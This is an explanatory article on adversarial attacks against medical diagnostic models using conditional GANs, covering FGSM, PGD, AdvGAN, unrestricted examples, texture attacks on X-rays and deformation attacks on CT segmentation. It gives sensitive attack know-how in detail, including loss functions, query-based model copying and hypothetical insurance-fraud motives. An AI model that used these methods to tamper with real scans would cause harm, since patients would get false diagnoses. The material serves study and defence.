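# Adversarial medical images made with conditional GANs: how they mislead diagnostic models, and the defences

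## Adversarial images and conditional image generators

An adversarial medical image is a scan that someone has altered or created to make a diagnostic model give a wrong answer. Most research on such images concerns faint noise, computed pixel by pixel and added to an otherwise unchanged scan. An attacker can instead use a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN). It consists of two neural networks that train against each other on real scans until one of them can produce new scans that meet a given specification, such as a mammogram with a mass in it or a particular patient's chest X-ray with one spot redrawn.

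The model under attack, called the victim model, is computer-aided diagnosis software that takes a scan and returns a score or a label such as "pneumothorax" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). Usually a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, looks at the same images and signs the report, while the software gives a second opinion or moves urgent cases up the queue. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues pointed to an exception from April 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first image model that diagnoses without a clinician's input, for eye disease caused by diabetes. They expected money to be the main motive for an attack. In their hypothetical scenarios, a clinic might need a model's confirmation before an insurer pays for surgery, and the insurer might prefer fewer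 confirmations.

A hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS) stores images from the scanner and sends them to the radiologist's workstation and to any diagnostic software. The files follow a standard format, DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), which stores the pixels with a header containing the patient's name, the date and the scanner settings. Anyone who can change the pixels along the way can change what both the radiologist and the diagnostic model receive.

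### What counts as an adversarial image

Write $f$ for the victim model, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its true label. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define an adversarial image $x'$ by two conditions:

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

The model must get the altered image wrong, and the distance $d$ between the altered image and the original must be at most $\epsilon$. Most authors take $d$ to be the largest change to any single pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). If $\epsilon$ is 5 grey levels out of 255, every pixel may change by up to 5 levels.

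The definition depends on an unstated assumption that an image so close to $x$ should still be labelled $y$. This is uncontroversial when the change is faint noise, but it fails when the change is an added tumour, which explains much of what is unusual about attacks that use conditional GANs.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. The two are equivalent when there are only two possible labels, diseased or healthy. With more classes, the choice matters. Hirano and colleagues, whose work Dong and colleagues review, found that untargeted changes transferred to other models better than targeted ones.

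Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute exactly how its output responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters, but may be able to send images to the model and estimate the response from the scores it returns. Otherwise, the attacker has to build the image against another model and hope that it also works on the victim, a property known as transfer. In a grey-box attack, the attacker needs the victim's parameters to train a generator but not to run it.

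### Computing the noise: FGSM and PGD

A neural network trains by means of a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters $\theta$. In a gradient attack the attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

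$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one value per pixel, and its sign shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss. The attack then shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the attacker replaces $y$ with the target label and subtracts the step.

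Goodfellow and colleagues explained that a change too small to see can affect a model's output because its effects add up across pixels. Suppose the model computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. The FGSM step shifts that sum by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays the same size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ and weights all of size 0.01, the sum moves by about 3.5. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and would typically move the sum by about 0.016, or 224 times less. The harm therefore comes almost entirely from the direction of the noise rather than its amount. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the attack to work.

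FGSM is quick and rough. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its designers aimed at speed and not at the smallest possible change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has changed too much back to the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their images were handwritten digits and small photographs, so the evidence for scans is indirect.

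PGD works very well on medical images. Finlayson and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and it labelled 94.9% of the test images correctly. After 20 steps of white-box PGD, it labelled none correctly. When they computed the noise on a separately trained network and transferred it, accuracy fell to 15.1%. The same black-box test reduced accuracy to 0.01% for a model that classified retinal photographs and 37.9% for one that classified skin lesions, so transfer varies considerably between tasks. The substitute network had the same architecture as the target, which makes the attack easier. Finlayson and colleagues would reply that this is realistic, since most medical image models start from the same few pretrained networks.

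### Generative adversarial networks

The word "adversarial" can cause confusion because in a GAN it refers to the contest between two networks during training. The images a GAN produces are adversarial in the earlier sense only if someone makes them to mislead a model.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the contest as follows. A generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. A discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

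$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real images scores near 1, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated images scores near 0. Training alternates between updating $D$ on a batch of real and generated images to raise the sum and updating $G$ to lower it. The inventors compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. $G$ learns only from a gradient passed back through $D$, which indicates how to change the generated pixels to raise $D$'s score. An attacker can add a second gradient from a diagnostic model.

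With networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, at which generated images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones and $D$ returns 1/2 for every image. Actual networks are not guaranteed to reach it. The usual conditions for convergence do not hold for them, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, and training can fail in characteristic ways. The inventors of GANs warned of one such failure, in which $G$ maps many different $z$ to the same image and loses the variety of the real data. Later researchers replaced the loss to make training steadier. Lesmes-Leon, Dengel and Ahmed (2025), in *Systematic review of generative adversarial networks (GANs) in cell microscopy*, list several replacements, including the Wasserstein loss, which measures a distance between the real and generated distributions and usefully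 tracks image quality during training.

### Adding a condition

A plain GAN trained on chest X-rays produces chest X-rays, but its user cannot ask for a diseased one. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, solved this by feeding an extra input, the condition $c$, to both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x \mid c)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid c) \mid c))]$$

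The discriminator now scores an image together with its condition $c$. A realistic 7 labelled 3 should get a low score, because no real 7 in the training data has that label. The generator can only do well if its output looks real and also fits $c$. Mirza and Osindero tried this on handwritten digits, using the digit's label as the condition. They presented the result as a proof of concept, and the plain GAN still did better on their own measure. They also suggested other conditions, including part of an image and other types of data such as text. Medical attacks have mostly used one of three kinds of condition.

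A class label is the simplest. The attacker asks for "malignant" or "benign" and gets a scan of a patient who does not exist. Yu, Song and Lu (2019), in *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, showed how to turn such a generator against a classifier, using digits and pictures of clothing. They added the second signal described above:

$$L = L_{\text{CGAN}} + \alpha L_{\text{fool}}$$

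The term $L_{\text{fool}}$ is small when the victim model gives the generated image a wrong label that the attacker chose, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term relative to realism. If $\alpha$ is too high, the images deteriorate. A first version generated the deceptive image directly. It worked well for pairs with similar outlines, such as pullover and coat, but poorly for trousers and sneakers. A second version generated an ordinary image and a separate noise pattern and added the two. It took 13 milliseconds per image, compared with 53 to 80 for four established methods, because a trained generator needs only one pass and no gradients. However, Yu and colleagues had full access to the victim model, and they themselves judged that people could still recognise most of the images.

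The condition can also be a whole source image. The task is then image translation, such as turning a healthy X-ray into a diseased one while keeping everything else the same. For an attacker, this has an advantage over submitting another patient's diseased scan. Finlayson and colleagues point out that X-rays and retinal photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could check a new image against the patient's earlier ones. A translated image should keep most of the features that identify the patient.

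The model for this approach is pix2pix, by Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. Its training data consist of pairs, a source $s$ and the correct result $r$, and its objective adds a penalty to the conditional GAN's:

$$\min_G \max_D \; L_{\text{cGAN}}(G, D) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r - G(s, z) \rVert_1$$

The penalty is the average pixel-by-pixel difference between the generator's output and the correct result. It keeps the large structures in place, but on its own it produces blurry pictures, because a blur keeps the average error low when several outputs are plausible. The discriminator makes the output sharper because it rejects blurry images as fake. Direct connections between the generator's early and late layers carry fine detail, such as the position of edges, from the source to the output. Isola and colleagues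 also tested what happens when the discriminator does not receive the condition. The generator then produced nearly the same street scene whatever the input, and a separate network that labels pixels got 22% of them right, against 57% with the condition. When they added the pixel penalty, the scores were 64% without the condition and 66% with it, so the condition matters most where nothing else ties the output to the source. One of their models trained on only 400 images, in under two hours on a single graphics card.

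Pairs are the difficulty in medicine. *Medical Image Generation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) classes pix2pix as a supervised method, and supervision here would mean the same chest in the same position with and without the disease. Hardly any such pairs exist. Unpaired training gets by with two piles of images, healthy people in one and patients in the other. CycleGAN, the best-known method, trains two generators at once, $G$ from healthy to diseased and $H$ back again, each with its own discriminator, and penalises the round trip:

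$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert H(G(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(H(u)) - u \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is a healthy image and $u$ a diseased one. If $G$ replaced the patient's ribs with someone else's, $H$ could not restore them, and the penalty would rise. This pushes $G$ towards changing only what separates the two piles. It is a push and no more: if the diseased images all came from a different scanner, the generator would learn to imitate the scanner too.

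The third kind of condition is a scan with part of it blanked out, which the generator fills to match the surroundings. This is called in-painting, and CT-GAN uses it to add and erase lung nodules in CT scans. In *Context Encoders*, Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) trained a network to restore missing regions of photographs by combining two losses, as in pix2pix. One compares the filling with the original content and gets its rough shape right. The other comes from a discriminator and leads the network to produce a single sharp filling out of the many that would fit. They departed from the standard recipe by giving the surroundings only to the generator. When the discriminator received them too, it could tell real from generated by the visible seam at the edge of the gap, and training suffered. A radiologist might also notice this seam. In-painting has a large advantage for an attacker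 because every pixel outside the gap can stay as it was in the patient's real scan.

### Noise-like changes and content changes

A victim model might correctly assign a 3% probability of pneumothorax to a healthy woman's chest X-ray. Two attackers, working separately, might each raise that probability to 99%.

The first runs PGD with a cap of 5 grey levels, which makes a noise-like change to the X-ray. A radiologist could not point to any difference, and the lung markings still run out to the chest wall on both sides. The image is still an accurate record of the woman's chest, but the model gets it wrong.

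The second attacker uses a conditional GAN to redraw the top of the right lung. The altered image shows a thin line at the edge of a partly collapsed lung and uniform darkness beyond it, as if air had got in. A radiologist would call this a pneumothorax, and so does the model. In a content change like this one, the model correctly classifies what the image shows, but the image itself is false. An attacker can also do the reverse and paint healthy tissue over a real tumour.

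Let $v(x')$ be the diagnosis that the visible content supports. A noise-like change leaves $v(x') = y$ but makes $f(x') \neq y$. A content change makes $v(x') \neq y$, and $f(x')$ follows $v(x')$. Whether the second case is a model error is disputed, but the woman gets the wrong diagnosis either way. A radiologist who looks at the first image can overrule the software. The second image can mislead the radiologist as easily as the model, and only evidence from outside the picture can reveal the fraud, such as an earlier scan, a repeat examination, or proof that the file is no longer the one the scanner made.

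Distance from the original does not distinguish the two kinds of adversarial image, because which kind is closer depends on the measure. A nodule drawn in a 40 by 40 pixel square alters 0.15% of a 1,024 by 1,024 image, whereas PGD noise may alter every pixel. The nodule image is therefore far closer to the original by the number of pixels changed, but farther from it by the largest change to a single pixel. Mądry and colleagues limited their work to the second measure and called for richer notions of visual similarity. The use of a GAN does not by itself mean that anything visible has been redrawn, since AdvGAN, for example, trains a generator to produce noise-like changes.

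### Measuring success

Two figures recur in reports of attacks. The attack success rate is the share of images on which the attack produces the wrong answer, usually counted among those that the model first got right. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Six invented X-rays show how both work, for a model that answers "diseased" above a score of 0.5:

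| X-ray | Patient | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | diseased | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | diseased | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| C | diseased | 0.40 | not attacked |
| D | healthy | 0.60 | not attacked |
| E | healthy | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| F | healthy | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The model starts with four right answers (A, B, E and F) and two wrong ones. The attacker alters the four images the model got right and makes it misclassify three, so the attack success rate is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Counting every wrong answer among all six images would give 83%, but that includes two errors the model made before the attack. Pairing each diseased patient with each healthy one gives nine pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the diseased patient has the higher score. The diseased patient scores higher in eight pairs before the attack, an AUC of 0.89, and in only two afterwards, an AUC of 0.22.

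An AUC below 0.5 means that the model scores diseased images below healthy ones more often than above them. In Finlayson and colleagues' white-box tests the AUC reached 0.000, with every diseased image scored below every healthy one. Accuracy and AUC can also disagree. As a control, the same team pasted ordinary patches, cut from the images that the model had classed most confidently, onto the test X-rays at random angles. Accuracy for pneumothorax fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%, while the AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539. Both results are possible only if one class far outnumbers the other in the test set, so that a model that can barely tell them apart is still usually right when it predicts the more common class. Accuracies and success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of each class in the test set.

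When an attack changes an image's medical content, the success rate also depends on how the correct answer is defined. Suppose a pneumothorax is added to a healthy patient's X-ray and the model flags it. This counts as a successful attack if the label describes the patient, but as a correct reading if it describes the altered image. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the image would fool a radiologist. Measuring that requires a reader study, in which radiologists judge real and altered images under controlled conditions.

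## Generators trained against the model they attack

An attacker can train a GAN's generator against both a discriminator and a diagnostic model, so that the generator learns to make images that look real but that the diagnostic model gets wrong. The diagnostic model stays fixed during training. It scores each generated image, and its gradient shows how to change the pixels to move the score toward the attacker's target. After training, the generator can produce each adversarial image in one pass, without further access to the diagnostic model.

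Computer vision researchers developed the main versions of this attack in 2018 and 2019, mostly using handwritten digits and small photographs. There are fewer medical applications, and the evidence for them is more limited.

### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, built AdvGAN, which several later attacks extend. Its condition is a whole source image, and its generator resembles those used for image translation. However, it doesn't output a finished image. It outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, a grid of positive and negative numbers the same size as the source $x$, and the attacker submits the sum $x + G(x)$. The training loss has three terms:

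$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

The term $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss used to train the victim model, with the attacker's target label $t$ in place of the true label. It is small when the victim classifies $x + G(x)$ as $t$.

$L_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual contest with a discriminator $D$:

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D(x + G(x)))]$$

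Here $D$ compares perturbed images with real ones from the original image's true class. If an attacker wanted a healthy X-ray to be classified as diseased, the loss from $D$ would push the altered X-ray to resemble other healthy X-rays, while $L_{\text{adv}}$ would push it towards images the victim model classifies as diseased.

The last term limits the size of the change:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \lVert G(x) \rVert_2 - c)$$

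The size $\lVert G(x) \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The penalty is zero for changes up to size $c$, then grows in proportion to the excess. Training adjusts the generator to lower the whole sum $L$, and the discriminator to raise $L_{\text{GAN}}$, the only part it can affect.

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN with terms removed from its loss. On handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss, 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% with only the fooling term and a plain penalty on the size of the change. It is odd that the discriminator helped, since its term works against the fooling term. Xiao and colleagues tentatively attribute AdvGAN's high success rates to its images being closer to real ones, but it isn't obvious why that should help against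 a classifier with no defences.

### The loss for a three-pixel image

Suppose an image has three pixels, $x = (0.4, 0.6, 0.5)$, and shows a healthy patient. The victim is a linear classifier that computes

$$s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 1$$

and gives the probability of disease as $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. For this image $s = -0.5$ and the probability is 0.378, so the model correctly answers "healthy". The attacker wants "diseased" and has set $c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$. The discriminator gives the original image a score of 0.8. The table compares three possible outputs of the generator, with invented discriminator scores that fall as the change grows.

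| $G(x)$ | $s$ | Probability of disease | $L_{\text{adv}}$ | $D(x+G(x))$ | $L_{\text{GAN}}$ | $L_{\text{hinge}}$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.97 | 0.8 | −1.83 | 0 | 0.61 |
| (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.44 | 0.3 | −0.58 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| (0.4, −0.4, 0.2) | 1.7 | 0.846 | 0.17 | 0.1 | −0.33 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the perturbation raises $s$ by $3(0.2) + 2(0.2) + 0.1 = 1.1$, enough to change the answer to "diseased". The first term is $-\ln 0.646 = 0.44$. The second is $\ln 0.8 + \ln 0.7 = -0.58$. The size of the perturbation is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01} = 0.3$, which exceeds $c$ by 0.1. The total is $0.44 + 0.2(-0.58) + 0.1 = 0.42$, the lowest of the three rows. Doubling the perturbation lowers the first term, but the realism and size terms together raise the total by more.

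The outcome depends on the weights. With $\alpha = 1$, the totals would be −0.86, −0.04 and 0.24, and the generator would learn to leave the image unchanged.

In practice the generator follows the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ rather than picking from a list. For this classifier the gradient is proportional to the weights 3, −2 and 1, so the generator learns to brighten the first pixel most, darken the second and brighten the third a little. PGD would use the same gradient to alter only this one image, whereas the generator trains on thousands of images and learns a rule it can apply to new ones.

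For their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first term with a margin. This is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, or zero once the target class is ahead. If "healthy" has a fixed score of 0 and "diseased" has the score $s$, the first term becomes 0.5, 0 and 0 in the three rows, and the totals become 0.13, −0.02 and 0.33. The largest perturbation is now by far the worst choice, because pushing an image further doesn't reduce the first term once the victim misclassifies it.

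### Attacking a copy of the victim

This form of AdvGAN is a grey-box attack, so training the generator requires the target model's parameters, which an attacker would rarely have for a commercial diagnostic product. Xiao and colleagues therefore also trained the generator against a copy of the target model. They made the copy by distillation, sending images to the target model, recording its outputs, and training another network to reproduce them.

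A copy of the victim made once, from ordinary images, was unreliable for training attacks. The attack succeeded 30.7%, 66.6% and 87.3% of the time on three digit classifiers, and the highest rate was against the victim with the same architecture as the copy. On two classifiers of small colour photographs, it succeeded only 10.3% and 13.3% of the time. A copy can match the victim's outputs on ordinary images but not on the strange ones that a generator makes. The attacker therefore alternated between training the generator against the current copy and training the copy further on the victim's outputs for the new adversarial images. This raised the success rates to between 90.1% and 94.0% for digits and to 78.5% and 81.8% for photographs. The attacker has to keep querying the victim during training and needs its scores, not just its final label. Diagnostic software that accepts scans only from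 the hospital's own system would offer few chances to do this.

AdvGAN did much worse against classifiers trained partly on adversarial images. Xiao and colleagues made images against an undefended classifier and then tested them on defended versions of it. The success rate was 5.6% to 18.7% for digits and 13.9% to 29.5% for photographs, although this was still higher than FGSM's in 14 of 15 comparisons. The abstract also mentions first place in a public contest "with 92.76% accuracy". That is the defended classifier's accuracy under attack, so it got 7.24% of the digits wrong, including some it would have got wrong anyway.

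A test on larger photographs, 100 images of 299 by 299 pixels, is more relevant to scans. Changes of at most 0.01 per pixel made the victim model give every image the wrong label that the attacker had chosen. When fifty online workers were asked to choose the more realistic photograph from pairs of originals and altered versions, they picked the altered one 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. Radiologists might do better when comparing a scan with the patient's earlier ones, but the result is consistent with AdvGAN's aim of making changes that look like noise.

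Later versions of AdvGAN kept the training setup but changed the generator. *AdvGAN++* (2019) starts from latent features, the intermediate values a network computes from an image, and claims higher success rates. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) addresses AdvGAN's difficulty in producing images that stay similar to the originals and also fool models other than the one it was trained against.

### Images with no original

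AdvGAN always starts from an existing image. Yu and colleagues dropped that requirement in their two label-conditioned generators. CGAN-F generates the adversarial image directly, while CGAN-Adv adds a separate noise pattern.

Yu and colleagues started CGAN-F from a generator already trained in the ordinary way and inserted an ordinary training step at regular intervals, so that training it to fool the classifier would not ruin its pictures. For CGAN-Adv they added two more terms to the loss. One controls the average strength of the noise, because training became unstable when the noise was too weak. The other passes the finished picture back through the discriminator with its original label, to keep the noise from wiping out the features that make a sandal recognisable. Adding noise can also push a pixel above the maximum of 255, a problem that had been overlooked, so they mixed four parts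 picture with one part noise.

These experiments demonstrated the attacks more than they measured them. Yu and colleagues stated that their attack had a high success rate but reported no rates. They showed a figure in which the classifier misclassified every CGAN-Adv image.

Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, gave rates for a similar design. The generator changed its digits too much if its loss kept rewarding the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. For example, 1s and 7s meant to be classified as 2s gained spots at the top and bottom and began to look like 2s. Tsai therefore counted the attack loss only for images that had not yet fooled the classifier, which serves the same purpose as AdvGAN's margin. Turning an existing generator into an adversarial one took only a few passes through the data, and its images changed little.

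Against classifiers trained to resist PGD, Tsai's generator succeeded 64.2% of the time on digits and 61.9% on small photographs, compared with 10.4% and 52.9% for the best gradient attacks listed against the same classifiers. He acknowledged that the comparison is unfair, because the rules limited the gradient attacks to small changes and his generator had no limit. He also did not measure how people read the images, so a "7" that really had turned into a 2 would count as a success, and he conceded that some of the photographs were unconvincing. The generator also needs retraining for each target label and whenever the defender changes the model.

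Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, took the victim out of the generator's training and used it afterwards. They trained a conditional GAN in the normal way, with an auxiliary classifier $C$ that learned to recognise the requested label. Then they fixed the generator and searched its inputs for a list of random numbers $z$ that would make it draw a deceptive picture. Where $y$ is the requested label and $t$ the wrong answer that the attacker wants, the search minimises

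$$L_{\text{fool}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{near}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{label}}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first term is the negative logarithm of the victim's confidence in $t$, so it is small when the victim gives that answer. The second is zero while every number in $z$ stays close to a random starting value, and it grows once any of them strays too far. Without it, every search might end at the same picture. The third is the negative logarithm of $C$'s confidence in $y$. It is small when $C$ still recognises the picture as a $y$, and here $C$ stands in for a human judge.

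*AT-GAN* (2019) argues that a picture can satisfy $C$ without looking realistic to a person, so this method needs human checks. Song and colleagues had five online workers label each picture, with the option of rejecting it as not legitimate, and took the majority vote as the true label. On real handwritten digits, the same procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

Judged in this way, the search succeeded 85.2% of the time against a digit classifier trained to resist PGD, and 84.2% and 91.1% against similar classifiers for house numbers and for the sex of a face. The pictures transferred less well. Song and colleagues tested the digits that people had read correctly on five other classifiers, which still labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of them correctly. Adding noise of up to 0.3 per pixel lowered these accuracies to between 63.0% and 84.9%, so the noise accounted for much of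 the transfer.

An attack that searches the images of a generator trained without the victim model can be easier to defend against than one that retrains the generator against the victim. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) compared the two and reports a success rate of about 80% for retraining, close to that of the search. When the defender then trained the classifier on the adversarial images, the search soon stopped working, because its generator could produce only the same range of images. The retrained generator adapted and exposed new errors. However, a search can work without the victim's gradients, as *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) showed with a generator of high-resolution images.

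### Why a limit on pixel changes does not cover them

Song and colleagues call these pictures unrestricted adversarial examples. Let $o(x)$ be the label that people would give an image $x$. An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image for which $f(x) \neq o(x)$. The usual definition also requires the image to lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of a real image that has the same label and that the model classifies correctly. Every ordinary adversarial example is therefore also an unrestricted one, but many unrestricted examples do not meet the usual definition.

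A defence built on the usual definition protects against small changes to real images. Some come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size can alter the model's answer. The stronger of two certified digit classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked had such a proof for 94.2% of the test images, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, so no attack within that limit could succeed on more than 5.8% of them. Yet people agreed with the requested label for 88.8% of the generated digits, all of which the classifier had got wrong. The proof remained valid, but it did not cover these digits because they were not near any of the test images.

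Enlarging the protected neighbourhood wouldn't solve this. If a generator shifts a digit's stroke one pixel to the left, some pixels go from black to white. The largest change to a single pixel is 1, ten times the certified limit, although nobody would read the digit differently. A limit of 1 would include every possible image, including all the other digits, and no classifier can give all of them the same label.

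The search still exploits the same weakness as FGSM. If the generator and victim model together behave roughly like a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$, many small shifts in those numbers add up to a large shift in the score. The shifts change the slant or thickness of strokes in the generated image rather than adding a faint pattern of noise.

Song and colleagues also tried to match their own attack's success rate by giving PGD a larger noise limit, but the noise became obvious. For the two certified classifiers, people could tell the PGD image from a real one 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for the generated digits, where guessing would give 50%. The generated digits were readable, but most did not pass for real.

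In medicine, $o(x)$ is hard to determine. Anyone can tell whether a digit is a 7, but judging a generated chest X-ray takes a radiologist, and if radiologists disagree, there is no patient to re-examine. The two best-documented medical attacks of this kind alter real scans instead.

### Changing texture in chest X-rays and skin images

In *Medical Image Classification Attack Based on Texture Manipulation*, Gu, Kong and colleagues (2025) at East China Normal University combined AdvGAN with CycleGAN, an unpaired image translation method. They argue that existing attacks were designed for ordinary photographs and spread noise over the whole image, where it can be visible, whereas medical classifiers rely more on texture. *LatAtk*, which presents an attack aimed at diseased areas, makes a similar criticism and cites work showing that disturbances outside those areas make adversarial scans easier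 to detect.

CycleGAN changes the texture, and its round-trip penalty discourages it from changing much else. But nothing in CycleGAN refers to the victim model, so Gu and colleagues added AdvGAN to secure the attack's success rate through its $L_{\text{adv}}$ term.

They tested the attack on a public set of chest X-rays and a public set of dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs of the skin used to look for melanoma. The X-rays are grey and show the inside of the chest, while the dermoscopy images are in colour and show a surface, so success on both would suggest that the method is not tied to one type of image. They claim in the abstract that the attack outperformed other leading attacks on both sets, but they give no success rates there and do not name the victim models, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

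The aim was an imperceptible change that preserved the content, which would make it a noise-like change, but this is hard to guarantee when the attack alters texture. Fine patterns in the lung can be a sign of disease, and dermatologists look at the pattern of pigment in a mole. A generator that alters texture until a classifier's output changes may also have altered the evidence a doctor would use, and only a reader study could show whether it had. In a later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) attack models that read hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each point. They attribute the weakness of these models partly to their reliance on relations between neighbouring pixels, which is close to the earlier argument about texture.

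### Deforming organs to mislead a segmentation network

The attacks described so far target classifiers, which give one answer per image. A segmentation network labels every pixel, for instance as liver, kidney or background, and so outlines the organs. Doctors use these outlines to measure organs and plan radiotherapy. A CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 labels, and an attack will change some and leave others. Success is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much damage counts.

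Organs differ in shape and position between patients, and a network may do badly on shapes missing from its training data. Chen, Bentley and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning*. Their attack slightly deforms the anatomy as well as changing its brightness. Earlier attacks on segmentation had mostly produced noise with no anatomical meaning. They also required the attacker to choose an object to hide or a false segmentation to aim for, which this attack does not.

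It combines a GAN with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers and then builds its output from a random draw. VAEs are easier to train than GANs but produce blurry images. Chen and colleagues avoided the blur because their network doesn't draw the scan itself. One part of it outputs a deformation $D$, which says how far to move each pixel, and another outputs a smooth map of brightness changes $V$. The attack applies both to the original slice $I_0$:

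$$I_{DV} = \text{warp}(I_0, D) + V$$

A discriminator compares the result with the original, and penalties keep $D$ and $V$ small and smooth. The victim enters the loss through the term

$$\big(\xi - H(S_0, S_{DV})\big)^2$$

where $H$ measures the disagreement between the network's segmentations before the attack, $S_0$, and after it, $S_{DV}$. It counts only pixels that belonged to an organ in $S_0$, since most of a slice is background. The term is smallest when the disagreement equals $\xi$, so the attacker can choose roughly how much damage to do. If $\xi$ is too high, the changes become so large that the generator can no longer fool the discriminator, and training is likely to collapse.

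Chen and colleagues attacked a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, using abdominal CT scans of 150 people in which experts had outlined the pancreas, kidneys, liver and spleen. They used scans from 60 people for training, 15 for validation and 75 for testing. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. If the network and the expert each mark 100 pixels as liver and agree on 80, the score is 160/200, or 80%. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered an organ's score by 30% of its original value.

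| Dice score (%) | Pancreas | Kidneys | Liver | Spleen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.07 | 94.74 | 94.71 | 94.76 |
| Needed for success | 56.05 | 66.32 | 66.30 | 66.33 |
| Attack with $\xi = 1$ | 70.66 | 90.06 | 59.51 | 37.12 |
| Attack with $\xi = 2$ | 53.59 | 60.07 | 11.19 | 17.21 |
| Attack with $\xi = 3$ | 31.49 | 43.43 | 5.82 | 26.58 |
| $\xi = 2$, deformation only | 70.46 | 82.04 | 75.06 | 70.47 |
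| $\xi = 2$, brightness only | 68.15 | 88.25 | 50.05 | 46.94 |

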